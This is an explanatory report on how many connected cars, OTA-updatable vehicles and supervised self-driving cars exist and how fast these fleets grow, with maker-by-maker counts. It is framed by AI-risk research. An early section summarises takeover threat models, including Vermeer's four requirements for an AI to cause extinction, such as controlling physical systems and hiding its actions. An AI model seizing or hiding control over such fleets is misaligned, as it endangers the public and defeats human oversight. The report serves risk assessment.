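# Size and projected growth of remotely controllable vehicle, drone and robot fleets

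## What counts as a remotely controllable machine, and how fleets are counted

A remotely controllable machine is a vehicle, aircraft or robot that takes software or commands over a data link from someone who is not standing next to it. The largest group is connected cars, which have a built-in mobile link to their maker. According to I-Connect007, the Swedish market-research firm Berg Insight put the number in active use at 338.0 million at the end of 2025. Drones, warehouse robots, household robots, humanoid robots and robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver aboard) make up most of the rest.

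A fleet could harm a measurable share of a population only if it is large, can be commanded from a distance, and can move. Most machines fail at least one of these tests. Smartphones are numerous and receive software remotely, but they can't move on their own. A 1995 hatchback can move, but nobody can control it remotely. Factories run 5 million industrial robots, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026 by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. Most of those are arms fixed in one spot, so they can injure a worker within reach but hardly anyone else. Robotaxis can move and be commanded remotely, but there are several orders of magnitude fewer of them than connected cars.

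### Why people worried about AI ask

Much of the interest in remotely controllable machines comes from research on misaligned AI, systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. A program on a server can write, persuade and break into other computers, but it cannot move objects itself. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that AI systems with bodies can cause immediate physical damage more easily than virtual ones. They list misaligned behaviour as one cause of accidental harm, along with badly specified goals and broken hardware.

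Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the American policy institute RAND, that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They still expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

Vermeer had sounded more sceptical in Scientific American a few months earlier. His team had looked for ways an AI might wipe out humankind and concluded that it would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. Large robot fleets are relevant to the second and fourth. But his examples of physical systems were nuclear launch and chemical manufacturing, and the threshold of harm that matters for counting cars and drones is far lower than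 extinction.

### Population-scale harm in numbers of people

Population-scale harm means death or lasting incapacity for at least 1% of a country's or the world's population. A second threshold of 10% is useful because some researchers on global catastrophes count only events that reach it. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a UN projection of 8.30 billion people for 1 July 2026, and AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024) gives 1.4 billion for China. The small country in the last row of the table is invented.

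| Population | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|
| World, 8.30 billion | 83 million | 830 million |
| China, 1.4 billion | 14 million | 140 million |
| A country of 10 million | 100,000 | 1 million |

The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 3–6% of the world's people, and the Black Death may have killed about 10%, according to EPFL, a Swiss technical university. So an event that reached even the lower mark worldwide would have few precedents. In a small country, an event that reached the same mark would be about 800 times smaller, so a fleet could become large enough to cause it long before it was large enough to cause the worldwide one.

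These marks will barely shift over the period that fleet forecasts cover, whereas fleets can double in a few years. The United Nations (2024) expects world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, so 1% of it would never be much more than 100 million people. Converting the number of people harmed into the number of machines needed also requires knowing the harm each machine does and the reachable share, which is the fraction of a fleet that one controller could command within the same short period.

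### Four levels of control

"Remotely controllable" machines range from a gadget that reports its position to a car that drives itself across a city. They fall into four control levels, based on how much a distant sender can do.

1. **Read data.** A driver fits a tracker so that an insurer can price the policy by how the car is driven, or so that the police can find it after a theft. The sender learns where the car is and can do nothing to it. Berg Insight counted 90.3 million active trackers of this add-on kind at the end of 2024, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Aftermarket car telematics arena drives past 90 million subscriptions*.
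2. **Change software.** A car maker sends an over-the-air (OTA) update, new software by wireless link, while the car stands in the owner's drive overnight.
3. **Command motion while a person is present.** In supervised self-driving, the maker's software steers, brakes and accelerates, and a human driver must watch and be ready to take over.
4. **Command motion with no person present.** A delivery robot carries lunch across a university campus with nobody walking beside it.

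The levels rank machines by how much remote control they allow, not by how much force they can exert. The lunch robot, a box on wheels that travels at about four miles an hour, is at the top level, while a two-tonne car that accepts only updates is at the second.

Machines can also change level. An update may turn a car that only accepted software into one that drives under supervision, provided that the car already has the necessary cameras, computer, and steering and braking motors. RAND's "software update away" therefore assumes that the hardware is already in place, which is true of only some fleets. Each fleet needs two counts, one of the machines that work at a given level today and one of the machines whose hardware would allow it.

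To show that robots will vastly outnumber the officials who have to oversee them, Vermeer and colleagues added together figures on the market for autonomous mobile robots, sales of autonomous vehicles and the volume of drone sales. They counted a hobby drone flown by a pilot standing in the same field the same way as a driverless car. They also treated machines sold as machines in use, and compared robots worldwide with the federal workforce of the United States alone. Their broad point may well hold despite these problems, but their total cannot serve as an estimate of how many machines someone could set moving from a distance.

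### What a fleet count includes

The installed base, or stock, is the number of machines in use at a given date. Shipments are the machines delivered to buyers in a period, whether or not anyone uses them. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's statistical yearbook, explains why the two can differ. The IFR would prefer to count robots when customers install them, but it accepts shipment figures because those are often all that suppliers have. At the end of the year, a shipped robot may still be in transit, in a warehouse, or with the firm that is building it into a production line. A reseller may also export it without the maker's knowledge, so it is counted in the wrong country.

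Counts also differ in whether a machine must have an active connection or only be capable of one. For 2024, Berg Insight's *Number of Connected Cars with Embedded OEM Telematics Systems to Top 500* (2025) counts 286.6 million subscribers to services that run over a car's built-in link, while Electronics Media's *Connected Car Forecast* counts 362.44 million cars with a built-in modem. The figures differ by 76 million, about a fifth of the larger one, but both could be right. The subscriber count is useful for selling services, but it is probably too low as a count of remotely controllable cars, since a car keeps its modem when a subscription lapses. The modem count is probably too high, since some of those modems may no longer connect to anything.

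Deployed machines, which are at work, must also be distinguished from announced ones, which are only planned. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* recalled visiting George Mason University six years earlier to see Starship's delivery robots, and writing that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He could not say exactly why, since the hardware needed no great breakthrough.

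The IFR follows an international standard that requires a robot to have some autonomy, so an arm that a person steers remotely counts as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. When a factory mounts an arm on a self-driving platform, the IFR lists the arm under industrial robots and the platform under service robots, so adding the two tables together counts one machine twice.

### From shipments to stock

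Forecasters mostly predict shipments, while the potential for harm depends on stock. One line of bookkeeping connects them:

next year's stock = this year's stock + shipments − retirements

Suppose a firm has 1,000 delivery robots in service in January, then ships 400 more and scraps 100 during the year. The next January it has 1,000 + 400 − 100 = 1,300. A report could correctly give 400 as the number of new robots or 1,300 as the number in service, but a total of 1,400 would wrongly include the 100 that were scrapped.

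The same calculation can be done with real figures. IFR (2025) put the stock of industrial robots at 4,663,773 at the end of 2024. Factories installed a little over 600,000 in 2025, which would have brought the total to nearly 5.3 million, but the IFR reported 5 million, so roughly 0.2 million robots left the count, allowing for rounding.

Outside Japan, whose robot association reports its own stock, the IFR assumes that every robot works for exactly twelve years, so it calculates the stock by adding up the last twelve years of installations. Müller acknowledges that this is a rough estimate. A pilot study with large manufacturers in 2000 suggested that the true average could be closer to 15 years. German and American tax rules write robots off over five or six years, which is probably too short for their actual working life because owners refurbish them. The cheap robots of recent years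 may last less than five years.

The assumed service life matters more for new kinds of machine than for factory arms. If a maker ships 100,000 units every year, the fleet eventually settles at 1.2 million if each unit lasts twelve years, but at 500,000 if each lasts five. When a product has been on sale for only a few years, no full generation has worn out yet, so the lifetime used in the forecast is a guess.

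### Doubling time

Growth rates are easier to compare when they are turned into a doubling time, the time in which a fleet grows to twice its size at its current rate:

doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

Here t is the period between two counts, the growth factor is the later count divided by the earlier one, and ln is the natural logarithm. The hypothetical delivery fleet grew from 1,000 to 1,300 in one year, a factor of 1.3, so its doubling time is 1 × 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years. At that rate, it would take nearly ten doublings, or about 25 years, to reach a million.

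The main risk in a doubling time is its assumption that the fleet will keep growing "at its current rate". The number of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, which gives a doubling time of about eight years. The IFR also reports that the stock has more than doubled in the past seven years, which takes average growth of over 10% a year. Growth has slowed a little, so a projection from the earlier rate would already be too high. Growth rates vary much more in young fleets, because a single large order can double their size.

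The doubling time also depends on whether the formula uses sales or fleet size. Installations of industrial robots rose by 11% in 2025, and the stock rose by 9%. In a young industry the two growth rates can differ much more, so the doubling time for sales doesn't show when the fleet will double.

### Who counts, and what they want

Regulators count the machines that people must register by law, such as cars and many drones, as well as permits for driverless vehicles. They have nothing to sell, so their figures are a good place to start. But registers leave out machines whose owners never register them and may include machines scrapped years ago. An agency seeking a larger budget may also benefit from a high count.

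Companies know their own fleets best, but they choose when to publish figures, and a firm raising money has a strong incentive to talk about the machines it plans to build. A figure in a filing to a securities regulator deserves more weight than the same figure announced at a product launch, because investors can sue over the filing.

Market analysts make money by selling counts. Berg Insight advertises its report *The Global Automotive OEM Telematics Market* (2025) as 270 pages of "unique business intelligence" with five-year forecasts. Such reports presumably sell better when the market is about to grow than when it is about to shrink. Investment banks have a more direct stake. Their analysts forecast robot and vehicle fleets and also rate the shares of the companies that build them, and the banks may hope to earn fees when those companies issue stock. Policy papers also use these sources.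 For example, Vermeer and colleagues drew on Goldman Sachs and the research firms ABI Research and Statista for their robot total.

The IFR is a trade association. VDMA, the German engineering association whose services arm produces the IFR's yearbook, calls the IFR "the voice of the global robotics industry" on its *World Robotics* shop page. The robot maker Fanuc sponsored the cover and editorial of the 2025 edition, and *World Robotics 2026* costs between €850 and €2,500 depending on the version. These commercial interests give little reason to doubt the count of past installations, because member companies have to report, nearly all suppliers do, and the IFR checks their returns against those of national associations. The forecasts are less certain because they rest partly on the opinions of leading robot manufacturers. The figures for service robots, which include most robots that move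 about, are also less certain. The IFR invites more than 900 companies to report how many of these robots they sold, and others have to estimate how many are in use.

The IFR also withholds any figure based on fewer than four companies, including data on individual companies, and antitrust law gives it good reason to. But a maker's software reaches that maker's machines, so anyone estimating the share of machines that can be reached this way needs a breakdown by company, and has to look for it in the companies' own statements.

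## Connected cars that take software over the air

Connected cars are the largest fleet of remotely accessible machines, but most of them cannot be driven remotely. The maker can read data from the car, unlock its doors and replace some of its software. In some cars, that includes the software that controls the brakes, steering or motor. The total therefore needs narrowing, first to cars that accept over-the-air (OTA) updates and then to cars whose updates can change this control software. Less evidence is available for each narrower group.

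### 338 million active connections

Berg Insight expects the number of active connected cars to rise from 338.0 million at the end of 2025 to 583.1 million at the end of 2030, or 11.5% a year. In the same forecast, yearly shipments of cars with a built-in connection grow far more slowly, from 72.6 million to 82.6 million. The fleet can grow faster than shipments because most connected cars are young, so new ones greatly outnumber those that leave it.

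The stock formula gives a rough number for the dropouts. Berg Insight's *Number of Connected Cars with Embedded OEM Telematics Systems* (2025) had 286.6 million at the end of 2024, so the number retired or disconnected during 2025 was:

286.6 million + 72.6 million − 338.0 million = 21.2 million

That is about 7% of the cars that were connected when the year began, which seems high for scrapping alone. Cars commonly last about 15 years, and ABI Research expected only 53% of the vehicles shipped as recently as 2021 to have a mobile link, so few connected cars can have been scrapped yet. Many of the 21 million are probably still on the road but have lost their connection because the owner let a service lapse or a mobile operator switched off an old network.

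The subtraction also mixes two measures. The 2025 edition counts "telematics service subscribers", while the 2026 edition counts an "active installed base" in one place and active SIM cards in another. A SIM card can stay active for emergency calls in a car whose owner has no subscription. If the newer measure is broader, the comparable figure for 2024 was above 286.6 million, and the calculated number of dropouts rises by the difference.

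The implied size of the world car market is a second sign that the base may have changed. Dividing shipments by the share of new cars with a connection gives about 82 million cars in 2024 and 87 million in 2025. That 7% rise is twice the growth Berg Insight reported for the year before. The 21 million figure is probably accurate only to within about ten million.

### Why growth is slowing

Berg Insight's 2026 edition puts the attach rate, the share of new cars with a built-in link, at 83% in 2025, up from 79% in 2024. Every new car sold in the European Union and its close neighbours had a link in 2025, because the law there requires cars to call the emergency services after a crash. The rate was 94% in North America and 90% in China. Russia, Japan and South Korea also count as developed markets. Elsewhere the rate is still only 30–40%, and most of the remaining growth has to come from there.

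The share of new cars that are connected has little room left to grow. Going from 83% to the 91% expected in 2030 would raise shipments by about a tenth, and the rest of the forecast rise depends on car sales growing by about 4% over five years. Berg Insight's *The Global Automotive OEM Telematics Market 9th Edition* forecast shipments of 82.9 million in 2028. Later editions forecast about the same number for later years, with 82.1 million in 2029 in the next edition and 82.6 million in 2030 in the latest.

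Shipments are nearly flat and a growing fleet loses more cars each year, so the fleet's doubling time lengthens. If the two editions are taken at face value, the fleet grew by 18% in 2025, which gives a doubling time of 4.2 years. At the forecast 11.5%, it would be 6.4 years. That forecast rate is an average over a period in which growth slows. If shipments rise by 2 million a year and 7% of the fleet drops out annually, the fleet reaches 578 million at the end of 2030, within 1% of Berg Insight's figure, but grows by only about 8.5% in that last year.

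Extending the same assumptions to 2035, with shipments staying at 82.6 million a year after 2030 and 7% of cars still dropping out each year, gives a fleet of roughly 765 million. The fleet would eventually level off near 1.2 billion, where yearly losses equal shipments. A longer service life would raise both numbers and a collapse in private car ownership would lower them, but neither would make the fleet double every few years again.

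### The rival forecast of 841 million

Rethink Research (2025), an analyst firm that covers the wireless industry, counted 362.44 million cars with a modem in 2024. It expects 841.21 million by 2030, when 43% of all cars on the road would have one, up from 21%. Its forecast is 258 million higher than Berg Insight's.

Part of the gap comes from idle modems, which only Rethink Research counts. Mobile operators sell connections to carmakers at a large discount, and carmakers often give buyers the first year free, but many owners don't renew. ABI Research found that up to 90% of subscribers to connected entertainment in mass-market models left after the free trial, although basic services such as emergency calling tended to stay on.

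Idle modems explain the 2024 gap between the two firms' figures reasonably well, but not the 2030 gap. The gap more than triples over that period, from 76 million to 258 million, even though both firms give reasons for it to shrink. Berg Insight reports that carmakers increasingly include core services free for long periods to keep as many cars connected as possible. Rethink Research expects mobile operators to get better at activating the modems in second-hand cars.

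The larger forecast is also hard to reconcile with the stock formula. It implies a net gain of about 80 million cars a year, after scrapping. Berg Insight's shipments for 2025 to 2030 add up to 466 million, assuming even growth between the two published figures. Adding all of them to 362 million gives 828 million, which is still short of 841 million even if no connected cars were scrapped for six years.

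Rethink Research may expect more new cars to have modems than Berg Insight does, but 83% of new cars are already connected, so that share has little room to grow. Rethink's earlier figures also cast doubt on its forecast. According to Computer Weekly's *5G drives connected car surge*, the firm had counted 279.3 million connected cars in 2022 and forecast 828.7 million for 2030. Its 2022 and 2024 counts imply growth of about 42 million a year, roughly half the pace its forecast now needs. Its 2024 count is a fair upper bound on the hardware in use that year. For 2030, Berg Insight's 583 million is much more plausible, plus perhaps another hundred million cars with idle modems.

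### Cars that accept updates

A car can have a modem without its maker being able to change anything in the car remotely. Early connected cars used the modem to call for help or report a breakdown, and many connected cars still use it for little else.

The best-known worldwide count of cars that take over-the-air (OTA) updates is now old. ABI Research's *A Smooth Journey to Next-Generation Vehicles* put the number of vehicles subscribed to such updates at 67.76 million in 2023 and forecast 418.6 million for 2030. It forecast that yearly shipments of OTA-capable vehicles would rise from nearly 28 million to 69.39 million. Adding those shipments, about 340 million over the seven years, to the 2023 fleet gives a total about 10 million short of the forecast, even if no vehicles are retired. ABI Research, like Rethink Research, seems not to have accounted for scrapped vehicles.

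Newer figures, which cover sales rather than stock, are higher than ABI Research's growth rate implies. JATO's *What global adoption trends for SDVs reveal about automotive competition* reports OTA capability in nearly 90% of new battery-electric cars and about 49% of new combustion cars across 45 national markets in the first half of 2026. Battery-electric cars were 17% of sales. If hybrids have OTA capability at the same rate as combustion cars, the overall share is about 56%, or nearly 50 million cars a year in a world market of 87 million. ABI Research's growth rate would have given about 41 million for 2026.

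The share varies widely by country. Japan trails India in OTA capability, perhaps because a third of its sales are kei cars, very small, cheap vehicles that often lack connected features. China is well ahead of both. ResearchInChina's *Smart Car OTA Industry Report, 2025-2026* reports 14.2 million new passenger cars with OTA there in the first ten months of 2025, or 76.2% of the total, and forecasts over 95% by 2030.

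Adding two years of ABI Research's expected shipments to its 2023 count gives an estimate of about 136 million cars that accept over-the-air updates at the end of 2025. BMW's figures lead to a similar estimate. In October 2024, BMW Group's *10 million and counting* reported that over 9 million of the company's more than 22 million connected cars accept updates. Applying that proportion to 338 million connected cars gives about 138 million.

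The close match is partly luck. BMW started early and sells expensive cars, so its share is probably above average, while ABI Research's path probably understates recent sales. The evidence supports only a rough estimate that 100 to 200 million cars were at the second control level at the end of 2025, which is perhaps half of active connected cars, and possibly fewer.

### Updates that reach the brakes, steering or motor

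The changes an update can make depend on how the maker has arranged the car's computers. A conventional car has dozens of small computers called electronic control units, each in charge of one function such as lighting, braking or climate control. The modem may be unable to update most of them. In a newer design, called zonal, a few central computers control a smaller number of units, and the maker can change much more of the car by updating the central software.

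The International Energy Agency (IEA) describes this change in *Vehicle software and software-defined vehicles* (2026). Tesla introduced over-the-air updates in 2012 and moved to a centralised design in 2017. All the models now on sale that combine a zonal design with extensive over-the-air capability are battery-electric, and most come from firms that make only battery-electric cars. Many other carmakers have centralised only partly, merging some functions into shared computers but keeping separate controllers for safety-critical systems.

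Older manufacturers have found the change hard. In 2023, Volkswagen scaled back its plan to write all its core software itself, and it later formed a joint venture with the American electric-car maker Rivian. Ford dropped its "fully networked vehicle" project in 2025.

S&P Global's *Automotive over-the-air (OTA) updates landscape* (2026) reports that most vehicles on the road never change after they leave the factory, apart from occasional updates to the maps, the entertainment system or the modem unit. Most other updates still have to be installed at a service centre or by the owner with a USB stick.

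There is no public count of cars whose OTA updates reach braking, steering or power. The IEA's category is too narrow to substitute for one, because a car can accept such updates without having a zonal design. BMW says it can update all the software in its 9 million cars, including combustion models. Its past updates have changed the drive system and driver assistance as well as the screen. Tesla had delivered about 8.9 million cars by the end of 2025, according to its quarterly reports, and nearly all of them accept updates of this kind.

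The two makers' combined total of nearly 18 million cars, minus scrapped Teslas, is a lower bound. Including Chinese electric-car makers would raise it considerably. The upper bound is the 100 to 200 million cars that accept any OTA update. The range between these bounds is the one that matters most for physical harm.

Even a deep update is slower than a command. BMW sends the new software to the car, but the customer has to start the installation. BMW customers installed 10 million updates in the five years to September 2024, about one for each car that can now receive them. The usual procedure spreads an update over days or weeks, though a maker could presumably design a system that doesn't wait for the owner.

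### Fleets by maker

Most updates go from a carmaker to its own cars, so the largest fleet a single sender can reach is probably closer in size to one carmaker's fleet than to the world total. Berg Insight named nine brands or groups with more than 10 million active connected cars each at the end of 2024. Toyota led with nearly 29 million, up from just over 23 million a year earlier, according to IT-Online. GM and BMW had over 20 million each. Ford and Volkswagen came next, followed by Stellantis, Mercedes-Benz, Hyundai and Audi. If each fleet is counted at the lowest number these descriptions allow, the nine together had about 129 million cars, or 45% of the world's connected fleet.

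Carmakers' own figures don't always agree with these. GM reported more than 11 million subscribers to OnStar, its connected-car service, in October 2025, up 34% in a year. That implies about 8 million in late 2024, when Berg Insight put GM's connected cars at over 20 million. According to Subscription Insider, OnStar had 12 million subscribers at the end of 2025 and should approach 13 million in 2026. That total already includes people who got the service with the car, so free subscriptions can't explain the difference. Berg Insight may be counting cars that are connected without an OnStar plan, or cars sold by GM's Chinese joint ventures, but it isn't clear which.

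Hyundai Motor Group, which includes Kia and Genesis, passed 10 million connected-car subscribers in June 2023, after doubling the number in 22 months. It expected to reach 20 million by the end of 2026, which would take nearly twice as long (Hyundai Motor Group, 2023).

| Maker | Fleet | Date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | nearly 29 million | end of 2024 | active connected cars |
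| BMW | over 22 million | October 2024 | connected cars; over 9 million accept whole-car updates |
| GM | over 20 million | end of 2024 | active connected cars, by Berg Insight's count |
| GM | 12 million | end of 2025 | OnStar subscribers, by GM's count |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 20 million | end of 2026 | subscribers, as forecast in 2023 |
| BYD | about 15 million | end of 2025 | electric and plug-in hybrid cars built since the start |
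| Volkswagen, without Audi | over 10 million | end of 2024 | active connected cars |
| Tesla | 8.9 million | end of 2025 | cars delivered since the start |

The figures for Tesla and BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, are cumulative production or deliveries, so they overstate the number of cars in use. BYD's early models may also have lacked modems. The table's order is misleading as a guide to depth of control, because Tesla comes last by size but may well have more cars that accept deep updates than Toyota does.

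The makers in the table are also less distinct than they appear. Berg Insight lists Audi separately from its parent Volkswagen, and together the two had over 20 million cars. Whether one sender could reach both depends on whether they share servers and software, which an outsider can't easily tell. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) plans to increase sharing across its three brands by putting one new entertainment and software platform, Pleos Connect, into about 20 million vehicles by 2030.

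A carmaker's total fleet is only a first estimate of how many cars can be reached through one system. I-Connect007 lists more than a dozen firms, including Bosch, Harman and WirelessCar, that provide carmakers with servers, update services or other connected-car software. A supplier that delivers updates for several makers might reach more cars than any one of them. However, local data rules push makers to run separate systems in different countries, which would divide a worldwide fleet among those systems.

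### Tesla's recall and the Oslo bus test

Carmakers already use over-the-air (OTA) updates routinely. ABI Research counted 15 American recalls that Tesla resolved with OTA updates between 2017 and March 2023. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, concluded that the cars did too little to keep drivers attentive while Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering. Tesla's remedy was new software with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver. In January 2024 China's market regulator announced a similar recall of about 1.6 million Teslas there.

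So one company could remotely change the behavior of well over three million cars in two countries. But Tesla sent the American update out in stages. In April 2024, after further crashes, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. The recall also didn't give Tesla a way to drive the cars. Most of their owners don't pay for Tesla's supervised self-driving software, and the cars that use it are a separate and much smaller fleet.

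In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding county, tried to find out what a maker could do to a vehicle without telling its owner. Its engineers took two electric buses into a mountain, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other a three-year-old model from the Dutch firm VDL.

The Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates, but the VDL bus could not. Yutong also had remote access to the control system for the battery and power supply, through a mobile link with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. Yutong could not steer the bus remotely.

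Ruter found that the capability existed but found no evidence that anyone had misused it. The test covered one vehicle, though buses of the same model presumably have the same link. Because the bus had few outside connections, Ruter could isolate it, and planned to delay incoming updates long enough to inspect them. A private motorist can hardly do that. The result puts the Yutong bus at the second control level, except that it can also be stopped remotely, which endangers people mainly by blocking traffic.

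### The American rule on Chinese and Russian software

The United States acted on this worry while it still had few such cars on its roads. In January 2025 the Commerce Department adopted a rule that bars companies from importing or selling passenger cars whose communication or automated-driving software comes from firms with close ties to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on communication hardware starts with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected cars in the country, even if they build them in American factories. The rule excludes heavy vehicles, so it would not have covered Oslo's bus.

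The fleet that motivated the rule was mostly hypothetical, since very few Chinese-brand cars were on American roads at the time. In February 2024 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, had asked people to imagine thousands or hundreds of thousands of Chinese connected cars that someone in Beijing could disable at the same moment. Even hundreds of thousands would be well below the two million cars that Tesla updated in the recall. The large fleets that Chinese makers can reach are in China, where people buy about 17 million new OTA-capable cars a year at the 2025 rate, some from foreign brands.

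Acting early makes sense because car fleets turn over slowly. A government that waits until a million suspect cars are on the road can stop sales of new ones, but those already sold will remain. If 7% of them leave the road each year, half will still be connected nearly ten years later.

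## Private cars that drive themselves under supervision

Cars with supervised self-driving, the third control level, are a small minority of the 338 million connected cars, but they matter more for the next few years than any other fleet. They already have the cameras, computer and motors needed to drive, so if they lack only better software, a maker could send it to millions of them within weeks. A robotaxi operator has to add cars one by one, and the world had only about 7,000 robotaxis in 2025, according to Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026).

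Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors on an October 2025 earnings call that the company had millions of cars that "with a software update become full self-driving cars" (*TSLA*, 2025). By December 2026 no such update had arrived, and Musk had conceded that the computers in about four million of those cars are too weak for full self-driving.

### Tesla's 1.74 million subscriptions

Tesla publishes the most detailed count. Its supervised software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, up 67% in a year. Tesla had delivered more than 10 million cars in total. These figures come from the company's quarterly results, which 苏 (2026) covers in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*.

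A year earlier there were 1.04 million subscriptions, which gives a doubling time of about 16 months:

1 × ln 2 / ln(1.74 / 1.04) = 1.35 years

Growth has sped up. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports a yearly rise of 51% for the first quarter, and the second-quarter rise was 56%. Total deliveries grew by only about 20% over the year to September, so most of the increase came from a larger share of owners paying. More than 75% of the new cars Tesla delivered in North America in the third quarter came with a subscription, up from just over 55% in the second. That share has little room to rise, so future growth will depend more on other countries and on people who already own a Tesla.

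Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) counts monthly subscriptions and one-off purchases but not free trials, so the total may include people who bought the software years ago and never use it. Tesla takes this definition from the 2025 performance award of its chief executive, Elon Musk, so he has a personal stake in the number.

### Old computers and new ones

New software could do more for some of the 10 million cars than for others, because their computers differ. Cars from before 2019 have neither Hardware 3 nor its successor, AI4, unless Tesla has replaced the original computer. Most of those sold between 2019 and 2024 have Hardware 3, and Tesla began fitting AI4 in 2023.

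| Group of Teslas | Cars delivered |
|---|---|
| AI4, the newer computer | 3.0–5.7 million |
| Hardware 3, the older computer | about 4 million |
| Sold before 2019, without suitable hardware | about half a million |
| Total, September 2026 | 10.2 million |

Tesla doesn't publish the number of cars with AI4, the newer computer, but its deliveries suggest a range of 2.96 million to 5.7 million. The lower limit counts cars delivered in the seven quarters since the start of 2025, all of which should have AI4. The upper limit is the total minus the two older groups. The true number is probably nearer the upper limit, because many cars sold in 2024 also had AI4. All these figures include cars that owners have since scrapped.

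Estimates of the number of upgradeable cars can shrink quickly, as Hardware 3 shows. Musk originally assured buyers that their cars had everything needed for autonomous driving. In April 2026 he admitted that Hardware 3 was not good enough for driving without supervision, and in December he told shareholders why, as WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) reports. A fault in the network controller cuts the chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data in and out of memory, to an eighth of AI4's instead of the third Tesla had planned. The company has announced no replacement computer, only a discount for FSD buyers who trade up to a new car. It gives Hardware 3 cars a reduced version of the software.

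WinFuture cites an estimate that only about 300,000 Hardware 3 owners bought the FSD package. If few other Hardware 3 owners pay monthly, around 1.4 million subscriptions would belong to AI4 cars, and another 1.5 to 4.3 million cars would have the newer computer but no subscription. An assessment of what a release could do should include those cars, because a subscription determines what the owner may use but doesn't change the hardware.

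### What one software release could change

In October 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that customers' cars would get the software that already drives the company's robotaxis. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that he expected unsupervised driving "somewhere around Q2 next year". Tesla tends to miss its dates for driverless cars. According to Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost*, Musk forecast a million robotaxis for 2020, and in October 2025 he expected the service to be in eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of that year. Tesla listed seven the following July.

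In 苏's account of the same call, Elluswamy said that the first customers' cars should be able to join the robotaxi fleet around that time, once Tesla had connected them to its geofencing and fleet-management systems. Geofencing confines a car to a mapped area, so the first release would probably allow driverless trips in only a handful of American cities. The new software, version 15, began reaching North American cars on 21 November, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), but drivers still have to supervise it.

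If a later release worked on every AI4 car, the number of cars able to drive with nobody aboard would jump from thousands to between 3 and 5.7 million. That is 400 to 800 times the world's 2025 robotaxi fleet. Even if Tesla enabled only the cars with subscriptions, the number would rise about 200-fold, far faster than any factory could add driverless cars.

It is not yet known whether AI4 is good enough for unsupervised driving. In its favour, Tesla's robotaxis include ordinary Model Ys, which already carry passengers without a driver and presumably use the same computer as a customer's new Model Y. But they work in limited areas, with staff available to help, and Tesla was wrong to think Hardware 3 would be good enough. Tesla's next chip, AI5, should have about ten times AI4's computing power, and Tesla plans to mass-produce it from the second quarter of 2027. If unsupervised driving needs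 AI5, the fleet capable of it will start near zero and grow only as fast as Tesla can build cars, perhaps two or three million a year.

Regulators can also delay a release. By the third quarter FSD was available in nine EU countries, where it had more than 100,000 users. In January 2026 Musk predicted approval across Europe and in China for February. *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026) reports that in December he was still hoping for both that month. Approval decides what Tesla may lawfully switch on, so it protects people much less from someone who has taken control of the company's software than from a company that obeys the law.

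### Chinese and other Western fleets

Other makers' figures are harder to compare because most are counts of cars sold with the equipment, and some of that equipment works only on motorways. The figures below are approximate and mostly about a year old.

| Maker or system | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| BYD, God's Eye | over 2 million, end of 2025 | cars sold; many for motorways only at launch |
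| Huawei's partners | over 1 million, during 2025 | cars sold with Huawei's system |
| Li Auto | 1.5 million, end of 2025 | all cars sold, so an upper limit |
| XPeng | 1 million, late 2025 | all cars built, so an upper limit |
| GM, Super Cruise | about 600,000, end of 2025 | subscribers |
| Ford, BlueCruise | about 129,000, early 2025 | cars of one model in an American safety inquiry |

BYD began fitting God's Eye to nearly its whole range in February 2025, including cars that cost under $10,000. The cheapest version could change lanes and take exits on motorways but couldn't yet handle city streets, though BYD can add functions by update. Huawei sells its driving system to several carmakers, including Seres for its Aito cars. Huawei may matter more here than any one of those brands because it writes the software for all of them. Li Auto and XPeng offer city driving on many models, but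 their totals also include older and cheaper cars without it.

The four Chinese rows add up to between five and six million cars, perhaps half of which could drive themselves in cities at the time. That would already have exceeded Tesla's subscriber count, though people may use the systems much less than the number of equipped cars suggests. When an analyst said in October 2026 that self-driving seemed to have become standard equipment in China, Musk replied that Tesla had not yet really established a technical lead over the local makers.

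GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads, mostly motorways, as long as they keep watching the road. Neither maker could make its current cars driverless as easily as Tesla hopes to, because the systems rely on detailed maps and don't have to handle city junctions. Mercedes went further with Drive Pilot, which lets drivers look away in slow or moderately fast motorway traffic under certain conditions. Mercedes sold the system on only two expensive models, in Germany and parts of the United States, and left it off the updated S-Class in 2026. Too few cars have it to affect any total here.

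### Forecasts to 2030 and 2035

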